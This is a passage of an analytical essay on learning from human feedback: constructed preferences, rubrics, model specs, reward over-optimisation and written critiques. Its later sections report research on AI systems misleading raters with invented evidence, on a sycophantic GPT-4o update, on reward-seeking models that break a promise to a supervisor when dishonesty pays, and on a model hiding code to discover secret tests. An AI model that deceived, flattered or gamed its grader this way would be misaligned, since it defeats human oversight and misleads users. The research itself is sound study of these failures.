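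The experiment also included mirror-image bets that lose money on average, to test whether players had set high prices because they enjoyed gambling and didn't want to sell. If players start from the largest amount at stake when they price a bet, they should undervalue the $ bet here, because it carries the large loss. In 85 of the 112 cases where they chose the $ bet, they gave the P bet the better price. A taste for gambling would have made this result less likely.

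The stakes were low, since most games used chips worth 5 cents, but economists who suspected an artefact were largely unable to remove the effect. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, recounts how David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen objections to the finding, designed experiments to discredit it, and found the reversals again.

A second experiment in Slovic's review is more relevant to how developers collect feedback. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Choosing seems to lead people to favour whichever option is better on the most important attribute, while filling in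 a number makes them weigh the attributes against each other.

If the road safety result carries over to summaries, comparisons may be more consistent than scores, but they also push raters towards the quality they consider most important, such as accuracy. The reward model would then learn a different trade-off from scores. The sceptics would look for the method that distorts the rater's true preference least, but Slovic concludes that people may have no such preference about complex, important or unfamiliar choices until they are asked.

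That conclusion has limits. Nobody needs to construct a preference for more money over less. Experimenters also eventually eliminated the reversals by using markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The traders may have discovered what they had wanted all along, or they may only have learned to give answers that others could not exploit.

### Whether more time would be enough

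Much of the theory in earlier sections assumes that a true reward function exists and that the person knows it or could find it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) states this assumption unusually clearly. In its model, a designer could write out her preferences as a computer program if she had enough time, but before she begins, she is unsure which program it will be. The paper calls this "specification uncertainty" and describes it with a probability distribution over reward functions.

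They need the assumption to define a catastrophe and distinguish it from an AI doing somewhat worse than it could have. They compare the AI's results with two reference points. One is what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. The other is a course of events unrelated to human preferences, which usually lacks everything people have built up for their own benefit. The closer the result is to the second, the worse the catastrophe. They use the designer's true reward function to value both reference points, so the definition requires that such a function exist.

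If preferences are constructed, the designer's uncertainty is different, because the program she ends up with could be any of several, depending on how she writes it. One could test this by having her specify the same goal twice, using two careful methods. In the road safety study, different groups used the two methods, and their answers differed widely.

Careful thought may not reconcile them either. Lichtenstein and Slovic published an interview with a student who had three times chosen a bet with a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over one with an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. He had also bid for each bet three times, always offering 400 points for the first and between 500 and 650 for the second. When asked, he said he was satisfied with both his bids and his choices. Most people in such experiments keep both answers even after someone points out the conflict.

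This is a problem for considered judgement as a standard, because if a rater's verdict depends on how she reaches it, some questions have no single answer. The standard still rules out many answers. No method of reflection would lead the designer in the lava example to want her robot destroyed, and recognising a catastrophe probably requires only this coarse agreement. So Marklund and colleagues' assumption is much safer for their purpose than it would be for deciding how much brevity to trade for accuracy.

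Slovic also describes a practical response. Economists often value a wetland or cleaner air by asking people what they would pay for it. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Robin Gregory proposed that survey designers instead break the decision into parts, help people weigh each one, and put the answer together openly. The designers would work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". This is close to settling a goal before writing it down.

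Architects have influence, however. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean on doctors who explain treatments to patients. A doctor whose explanation helps form a patient's preference bears some responsibility for that preference and has to avoid dominating the patient. Anyone who drafts a specification for other people is in the same position.

### Options that a person cannot rank

Some preferences may stay incomplete however long a person reflects. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a choice between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may find these lives good and bad in such different ways that she neither prefers one nor considers them equal.

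Being unable to rank the two lives is different from valuing them equally. If she valued them exactly equally, a slightly higher salary abroad would settle the matter, but it probably won't if she cannot rank them.

Reward functions cannot represent this, because two numbers are always either equal or unequal. Suppose raters split evenly between summaries A and B, whose merits are very different. When a small flaw in A is fixed, raters prefer the improved version, A+, to A 73% of the time, but they still split evenly between A+ and B. No set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces all three results. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit scores A+ above B by 0.32 and B above A by the same amount, so it predicts a 58% majority for both pairs on which raters split evenly. At the drift penalty that Stiennon and colleagues used, a perfectly trained model that was initially equally likely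 to produce A+ and B would then produce A+ more than 500 times as often as B.

Uneven attention could produce the same pattern, so comparisons alone do not show whether a rater overlooked a difference or could not weigh it. The usual interface makes the two harder to tell apart by requiring an answer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that a person forced to choose between options she cannot compare will look imperfectly rational to the system, because she may choose differently the next time. In the off-switch game, a forced choice could therefore weaken the robot's reason to defer to her, just as a real mistake would.

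Tan and colleagues do not think this rules out reward learning everywhere. When people buy groceries, plan a trip or check maths homework, they are generally willing to trade one value against another, and a single score can describe the result. Summarising forum posts is probably such a task. The difficulty is greatest for a general assistant that helps someone with many kinds of decision over many years.

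### Standards that belong to a role

Besides incompleteness, such an assistant faces the problem that preferences change. People learn, get used to what is available to them, or deliberately take up a new way of life. An assistant could aim at what its user would want if she were better informed, but some changes alter a person without making her better informed. In those cases, no amount of information determines which version of her the assistant should serve.

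Tan and colleagues therefore argue that an AI system should aim at the standards appropriate to its role. They think RLHF already does this, although developers describe it differently. A contractor who compares two summaries judges which is better by the criteria on her instruction sheet, rather than which she would enjoy reading, so her answers are data about that standard.

The question people are asked determines which standard their answers reflect. In one hypothetical case, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Asking whether such a model would be a good thing overall would bring in legal and moral considerations, and the majority's enjoyment would not be enough to answer that question. Both sets of answers could be honest and accurate, but training on them would produce different systems.

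The proposed standard for a general assistant is to act as a good assistant would. It would not assume that it knows what the person wants. If she had to choose between things she could not compare, it would help her understand the options and leave the decision to her. It would recognise that her values can matter more than her immediate request, and it might refuse to help her hurt somebody else. The people affected by such systems would negotiate the details of the standard.

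This doesn't remove the problem, because people disagree about what a good assistant would do just as they disagree about what they want. Tan and colleagues leave the content of the standard for society to decide. But people can read a proposed standard and argue about it, which they can't easily do with a reward model.

The argument also supports only part of the view that goals must be written down first. Tan and colleagues have no objection to a system learning the standard from human judgements, as long as the judgements are about the right question. Good assistance may be easier to recognise than to describe, in which case the optimists' argument applies to the standard too.

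### How a written standard enters training

For most of RLHF's history, written criteria influenced the model only through people who read an instruction sheet and applied it. Newer methods give the criteria directly to a model.

In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model answers a request, criticises its answer using a written principle, and revises it. The developers then train the model on the revisions. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers using similar principles, and its choices replace human comparisons about harmfulness. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to work out which ones apply before it answers.

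These methods remove one source of error, because the principle no longer has to be conveyed through thousands of quick human judgments. The result now depends on how the model interprets the text. In 2024 Tan and colleagues doubted that models could interpret principles reliably, citing studies in which models handled nuanced moral questions and self-criticism badly. Those models are now very old, so the studies are weak evidence about how well current ones read a principle. The studies also don't address the separate problem that a model may read a principle competently but not as its author meant it.

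Rubrics apply the same idea to a single task. In 2025 and 2026 developers increasingly used them for work that no program can simply mark right or wrong. The rubric divides quality into items that an output either meets or fails, a language model checks each item, and the reward is the weighted share that the output meets:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if the output meets item i and 0 if it does not, and wᵢ is the weight of that item.

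A rubric for summaries of the forum post by the young man with a first date at the beach might give 3 points for stating that he wants advice, 2 for mentioning the beach and 1 for mentioning his three years in a relationship. A summary that meets the first two criteria would score 5/6, or 0.83, and one that meets the last two would score 3/6, or 0.5. The weights specify trade-offs that OpenAI's raters had to learn through practice because their instruction sheet did not specify them.

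But somebody has to choose the weights. A summary that meets all three items also scores a perfect 1 even if it invents an engagement. The rubric is an incomplete goal of the kind that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed, so training hard on it can sacrifice whatever it leaves out. Leike advises refining a rubric after training against it, which treats the first version as a draft.

### Rules and judgement in OpenAI's Model Spec

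A general assistant receives requests that no rubric anticipated, so its developer has to decide how much to leave to the model's judgement. OpenAI sets out its decision in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, argues that models have to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions, so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions don't address.

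OpenAI's revised Model Spec is built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America reported in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) that OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance and added a part on how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what the user wants. The rules about authority remain, with OpenAI setting the boundaries, developers directing their applications within them, and users directing the model's work within both.

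In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts line by line and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the absolute prohibitions unchanged. According to Mowshowitz, the Spec still consists of rules for action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasises character and virtue, and the two documents have if anything become less alike. An outsider can check whether a model broke a rule more easily than whether it showed good character, but a rule gives less help in a situation its author never imagined.

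In a passage on considered judgement, the Spec warns equally against a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email that she might regret, the model can raise that possibility and help her think. But it should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made.

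OpenAI has thus declined to let a model act on its own forecast of a user's considered judgement, on the grounds that this would undermine the user's agency, even though considered judgement is the most demanding of the four standards in the first section. The psychology of constructed preferences gives a second reason. If the user forms the preference by reflecting, and could reflect in more than one way, the model has no single future decision to forecast.

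The email also shows how written principles conflict. Faithfulness to her request favours helping her send it, while care favours slowing her down, and the text does not specify how hard the model should press. Mowshowitz observes that the five values often conflict. The main new criticism in the review is that many of the Spec's added examples teach nothing about difficult cases, because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once. If every value favours the same answer, an example doesn't show how to weigh the values, just as comparing a good summary with a terrible one shows little about how to weigh accuracy against brevity.

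Even sorting principles into kinds takes interpretation. The old Spec called for models to love humanity and be curious, and the revision removed much of this on the grounds that it was guidance on style. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

Settling goals and writing them down does not guarantee that a model will follow them either. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

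### What a criterion means to different people

When raters disagree, the developers may have left something undecided. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) separate two choices that developers make whenever they collect feedback: whether raters judge something broad, such as which answer is better, or something specific, such as honesty, and whether the developers define that quality or let raters interpret it. If the developers define it, a rater who disagrees with the rest has probably misunderstood or made a mistake, but if they leave it open, her disagreement is information about how people differ.

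Developers do not always make clear which they intend. Ziegler and colleagues called evaluating summaries subjective, and on the same page considered treating disagreement as noise and averaging it out, though they doubted that this would resolve every ambiguity. Definitions do not remove disagreement either. Kirk and colleagues mention a project at the Chinese company Baidu that gave raters precise definitions of coherence, informativeness, safety and engagingness and still found low agreement.

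In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed how such disagreements arise. They built EvalGen, a tool that helps people turn written criteria into automatic checks on a language model's output. EvalGen does not train the model, but using a rubric as a reward requires the same translation from words into scores.

EvalGen uses GPT-4 to suggest criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. For each criterion, a language model writes several candidate checks, some as short programs and some as instructions to another language model. While the user waits, she marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then keeps the checks that agree best with her marks and shows her a report card of how closely they agree.

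Nine practitioners who use language models in commercial products tried EvalGen on a task adapted from a real application, in which a model extracts the names of things mentioned in tweets. They could start from the suggested criteria, write their own, or mark a few outputs first.

All nine people had a criterion against hashtags in the extracted names. One took it to mean that the model should ignore "#Nike" entirely, while another wanted the model to extract "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same check, which looked for the hash character. This check didn't suit the person who wanted "#Nike" ignored, and further marks could not help her because every candidate check rested on the other interpretation. Both people were paying attention and could have defended their readings. The criterion was underspecified, but they couldn't tell this from its wording until they saw particular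 outputs.

### Criteria that change during grading

The participants also changed their minds. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two began with the rule that every extracted name must be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, both decided that only most of the names should be. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". People find out what their criteria are by grading outputs, even though they need criteria to grade them.

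Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging outputs. This is a strong claim to base on nine people and one task, especially as the participants had no time for many rounds. Their criteria might have settled after an hour or two. The researchers doubt it, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them, so a new model with new kinds of output could restart the process. Teachers do something similar when they revise a marking scheme after reading the first essays and then regrade them.

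The study is good evidence for the optimists. One participant noticed that the model sometimes kept a name from a hashtag but dropped the symbol. She had not anticipated this case, and judging the output made her think about what the rule should be. "I think it's hard to know until you see it", she said. As with the backflip, the information came from looking at outputs, but here people could then put some of it into words. A team that grades a hundred outputs before finishing its rubric will probably write a better one.

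It also gives those who want written goals an argument against using the grades alone. Suppose a user rejects an output with nine proper nouns out of ten in the first half of a session but would accept it in the second. A reward model trained on all her grades learns a compromise that matches neither rule. The model cannot detect that she changed her mind, whereas a written criterion with a record of its revisions shows what changed and which outputs need rechecking. One participant twice marked an output as bad without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades, so those two labels reflect a rule the participant no longer held.

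The proper-noun rule is harder to judge because it has two possible explanations. The participants may have realised that they never needed every name to be a proper noun, in which case a team that adopts the new rule gets a better goal. Or they may have relaxed their standard to fit what the model could manage, in which case the team gets a goal that accommodates the system's faults. The sceptics' problem recurs here because the grades are the same in both cases.

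*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), a later study with domain experts and lay users, raises the same doubt, because its participants also refined their criteria and added new ones after reading outputs. But some of their earlier concerns became less common, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. A list written before anyone sees an output is incomplete, but it preserves concerns that people might otherwise overlook once they read the outputs.

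Criteria drift is a problem for assistance games too, although it seems to call for continued interaction. The standard version assumes that the person already knows θ, but EvalGen's users were still working out theirs, partly in response to what the system showed them. An assistant in this position influences the goal it is trying to learn, so it would need a way to tell whether the user understands her task better or has merely got used to the assistant's mistakes.

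## Whether human judgement stays reliable when a model is trained to please it

Raters who train a system are in much the same position as EvalGen's users. Each round of training changes the outputs they have to judge, in whatever direction wins their approval. If judging outputs is easier than describing good ones, as optimists believe, raters should keep telling better outputs from worse ones as the system improves, and more training on their judgements should keep helping. If raters make systematic errors, as sceptics believe, training should amplify those errors, so that approval keeps rising after quality has stopped improving.

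Score and quality can differ for three reasons. The goal may have been vague or incomplete, the raters may have misjudged the outputs, or the reward model may have mispredicted the raters' judgements. The first two are directly relevant to whether feedback can exceed the specification. The third is more of an engineering fault, which more data or a larger model can reduce, and much of the best-known evidence concerns only this fault.

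### The over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation in the setting OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. Buying enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the raters. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and checked the results with the gold model.

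They measured optimisation by how far the language model had drifted from its starting point. Drift here means the KL divergence, the average of log(p_new / p_start) over the optimised model's answers, and d is its square root. One way to optimise is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The gold score then follows

R = d × (α − β × d)

With reinforcement learning it follows

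R = d × (α − β × log d)

α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation pulls it back down.

For illustration, let α be 1 and β be 0.25 in the best-of-n formula. Picking the best of 6 answers raises the gold score by 0.74, and picking the best of 150 raises it by 1, the maximum. With 22,000 answers the gain falls to 0.75, and with about 24 million it falls to zero. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores.

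Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall in quality. Suppose the model's score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average then has an expected true score 1 point above average, so harder selection still improves quality, at half the apparent rate. For quality to fall, the errors have to get worse as the outputs become more unusual. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and optimisation will lengthen answers past the point where this is true.

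The gold model, which supplied the "true" reward in this experiment, also made mistakes. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to a small reward model, was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which the gold model scored far lower. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model gave this wrong answer 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the correct answer, the sponge. Gao and colleagues point out that results for single questions are erratic.

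In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the same model provided the labels and the final check, so the labels could not contain rater error. They say that over-optimisation also comes from the mismatch between labels and what people intend, which their experiment leaves out. Their curves are therefore evidence about reward models, although people often cite them as evidence about human feedback in general.

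### What more comparisons can buy

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the pattern remains remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Gao and colleagues could not cleanly describe how it depends on the amount of feedback. They found only that more comparisons helped, and that a reward model learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000.

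Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a formula for this. In their theory, the best gain that M comparisons can support when drift is limited to K grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

They compare the problem to picking the best of many random draws. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million is only about 4.9 above, so each further improvement takes many more draws. The formula also suggests a limit on how far a developer can safely let the model drift. This limit should grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million would roughly double it.

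They tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gain closely followed √log M, which rises by only 40% over that range. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

Another version of the test used noisy labels, about a third of which contradicted the gold model's scores. The gain still grew in roughly the same way, but the fit was looser. Because the noise was random, the result does not cover errors that raters share. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences among the things still to be tested, so the "true" reward in this work is still a model, four years after the original curves.

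### Reward models on unfamiliar outputs

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed why a reward model can pass its tests and still fail in use. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models on the same data by pretraining five models with different random seeds and fine-tuning each one five times. On ordinary Reddit summaries, the reward models of the largest size matched raters' choices 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two of them with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time.

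Eisenstein and colleagues call such reward models underspecified. The comparisons determine how a reward model should score familiar outputs, but its scores for unfamiliar ones depend partly on chance. Optimisation favours outputs with unusually high scores, and the reward models disagree about those outputs. A reward model's accuracy on a test set is therefore a poor guide to how well a system trained with it will perform. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) draws the same distinction for reward models that write out their verdicts in words.

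Averaging several reward models should help if they err in different ways, and it did when the models were used to choose among Reddit summaries. With a single reward model, the chosen summary beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five that shared their pretraining, and to 90% with five pretrained separately. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons judged the summaries, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. Evaluation with a separate language model also favoured the ensembles, but it showed more over-optimisation.

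Ensembles have a limit, which *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives mathematically. As an ensemble grows, training against it approaches training against the average reward. As with pooled raters, shared errors remain. Eisenstein and colleagues found several, and the causes differ:

| Task | What training did | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers | Lists rose from about 8% of answers in the rating data to about half | Reward model, since preferred and rejected answers contained lists equally often |
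| Reddit summaries | Length doubled, as did the longest stretch of copied text | Raters, who slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying |
| News summaries | Summaries became shorter and dropped numbers | Incomplete goal, since the reward covered only factual consistency |

In the Reddit result, a slight preference in the labels became a strong tendency in the model, as sceptics predict. The result also repeats the copying that Ziegler and colleagues saw in 2019. In the news task, the reward models may have judged factual consistency quite well. A summary that says very little contains very little that is false, and the reward gave no credit for saying more. Improving the reward model would not fix this unless somebody also changed the goal.

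### Limiting drift and collecting fresh labels

The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early. A stronger penalty made the gold score settle sooner, but at any given amount of drift, the penalty did not improve the score. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. Eisenstein and colleagues object more generally that a drift penalty does not correct the reward model's errors, and that developers want the model to move away from its starting point when they can be confident the change is an improvement.

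Fresh labels attack the problem more directly, because raters can judge the new outputs that the reward model gets wrong. If developers train in k equal rounds and replace the reward model before each one, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning becomes

R = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the score from a single round peaks at 1.36, when d is about 2.7, and falls to 0.62 when d reaches 6. Two rounds with d = 3 each would instead give a total of 2.70, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the values of d add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites later experiments in which repeated retraining did slow over-optimisation, but each round gained less than the last. Other researchers try to keep the reward model up to date throughout training. The method in *Real-Time Aligned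 Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) makes small, repeated updates to the reward model using information from the model it is scoring.

However, fresh labels help only if raters can judge the new outputs. An experiment to test this has to measure how accurately people judge the model's outputs before and after training, on tasks with known answers.

### Higher approval without better answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Each question had an answer key from several people who had worked without a time limit, and each program was run against 34 tests on average.

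The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. In each task, the raters judged outputs for 250 questions from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them. They earned more money for correct judgements.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's ratings of answers and arguments for this task, and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they had too few human ratings, so they simulated a rater. Students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

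| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs, simulated rater | 14.3 | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the reward model made for the task, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards, so they had not become lazier.

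After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, including statistics, was more convincing. Its programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on the tests they wrote. Wrong programs often passed all of a student's tests, although those tests had never been part of training. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the original model's program failed the student's tests.

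This is the best direct evidence for the sceptics. Each answer was either right or wrong, so a vague goal cannot explain why raters were misled. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on correctness itself, it gave more right answers and misled people far less often when it was wrong. The fault therefore lay in the reward, whose flaws matched people's own closely enough to fool even raters who had played no part in the training. As in Xing's model of limited attention, raters failed to see differences between answers, but here training made those differences harder to see.

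However, the raters had only three minutes, which is too little to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, so they often had to rely on the model's argument. The simulated rater had an obvious built-in weakness, and unsurprisingly the model exploited it. Both language models had 7 billion parameters and are now very old, and a current model would get far more of these questions right. More time or help from an AI critic (the subject of the next section) might also have changed the result. Still, the experiment shows that fairly ordinary training can raise raters' approval while lowering their accuracy.

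### The flattering GPT-4o update

Wen and colleagues' raters at least knew what they had to judge. A ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-up has no instructions, and may mean that the answer was correct, kind, or what she hoped to hear.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

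The update combined several changes that had each looked good individually, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. The model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. These explanations are OpenAI's own early assessment, and it gives no figures for how much each signal contributed.

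The checks before release relied on much the same kind of approval. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

Those testers give optimists some comfort, because they noticed a fault before anyone had an evaluation for it. Users also helped to expose it within days of the release. But the judgements used in training were quick reactions to single answers, where a little flattery is pleasant. The failure arose mostly because that kind of approval differs from considered judgement. It also arose partly because the goal was unsettled. Somebody had to decide how much users' ratings should count against everything else, and no number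 of ratings could settle that. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so on this point the written specification was better than the feedback.

### Learning to please the grader

The problems described so far come from errors in the feedback or in how the reward model interprets it. A system might also learn the wrong goal from entirely correct feedback. If a grader always rewards honesty, a model that has learned to be honest will behave the same as one that has learned to do whatever its grader rewards, so no score will distinguish them.

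In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to tell such models apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. To test for this, they change those beliefs and observe how the model's behaviour responds.

The researchers make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents imply that the grader rewards code with single quotation marks while users prefer double ones, and the other copy's documents imply the reverse. Both copies then write code. If the first uses single quotation marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the "grader gap" is 40 points. The grader and users must have conflicting preferences because a model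 told only that the grader likes single quotation marks might reasonably infer that users like them too, and use them to please the users.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later stages favoured the grader more, whether it conflicted with the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set any two of those three against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little. This counts against the explanation that later stages simply absorbed the documents better.

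A further test concerned honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, and then cannot finish its task without it. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Documents imply the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents imply the grader rewards honesty |
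|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late model was very honest when it believed honesty earned reward, and mostly dishonest when it believed otherwise. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

To check the method, the researchers also tried it on models whose leanings they knew. It mostly identified whom a model had learned to please, although it performed poorly on three of four tests with a model trained to please users. It also found much larger gaps for a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding habit, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points.

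The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run, on mostly short programming tasks. The grader in the documents was also an automatic code scorer, so the study does not show a model learning to please human raters. RLHF creates the same ambiguity, because "do what the rater wants" and "do what the rater will approve of" predict the same labels whenever the rater's judgement is sound. Gao and colleagues left deliberate manipulation of the reward out of their 2022 analysis because the models of the time were too weak for it. That reason no longer holds, since Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation by the testing organisation METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to find out about a task's secret tests.

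Reward-seeking is hard to remove by adding feedback, because when the labels are correct, a reward-seeking model can earn as much reward as an honest one by giving the same answers. If it loses reward for a lie because it mispredicted the grader, it may only learn to predict the grader better. When the grader is wrong, training rewards the answer the grader prefers over an honest answer.

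## Whether critiques help people give better feedback

If training rewards whatever the grader prefers, one remedy is to make the grader's judgements better informed. Critiques, which describe what is wrong with an output or how to improve it, can help. A rater can write one to explain why she rejected a summary, such as "this leaves out what he wants advice about", which gives the system information that her choice between two summaries doesn't. A model can also write critiques for the rater, which may help her notice errors she had overlooked, such as a wrong date.

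The first use gives the system more information about what the rater wants, while the second gives the rater more information about the output and can bring her quick verdict closer to her considered judgement.

### Learning from a person's critiques

A demonstration gives a system much more information than a comparison does, but takes much longer to produce. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) place written feedback between the two.

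*Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method for training a model with written critiques, called Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF). A model attempts a task, and a person writes what is wrong with the attempt and how to fix it. A second model, the refiner, uses the task, the attempt and the critique to write several improved versions. A filter selects the good ones, and the developers train the original model on them. The trained model needs no critiques because it has learned to write something like the improved version on its first attempt.

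In one example, a program should have added up every other number in a list but added up all of them. In a critique, a person explained the mistake and suggested selecting every second item before adding. The refiner made that change, and the new program passed its tests.

Chen and colleagues tested ILF on MBPP, a set of 974 basic programming problems with three tests each. They chose problems that a model with 6.1 billion parameters had failed to solve in 30 attempts, and hired people to critique and repair one failed program for each. The refiner learned from 44 of these repairs. It then produced at least one correct program for 61% of 128 other problems, which gave 78 programs for training the original model. The table shows how many of 100 new problems the model solved on the first attempt.

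| What the model trained on | Solved at first attempt |
|---|---|
| No further training | 26% |
| The benchmark's own solutions | 22% |
| Repairs by another model, using that model's critiques | 19% or 25%, depending on the prompt |
| Repairs written by people | 33% |
| Repairs by the refiner, using people's critiques (ILF) | 36% |

The paper's headline result is a rise from 22% to 36%, but the 22% comes from a model that had become slightly worse after training on the benchmark's own solutions. The gain over the untrained model is 10 points. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's solutions were too unlike the model's own writing, and that the refiner's programs were closer to it and so easier to learn from. The part of the gain that comes from this similarity has nothing to do with what people wanted. The tests already defined success, so the critiques could only help the model reach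 a fully specified goal.

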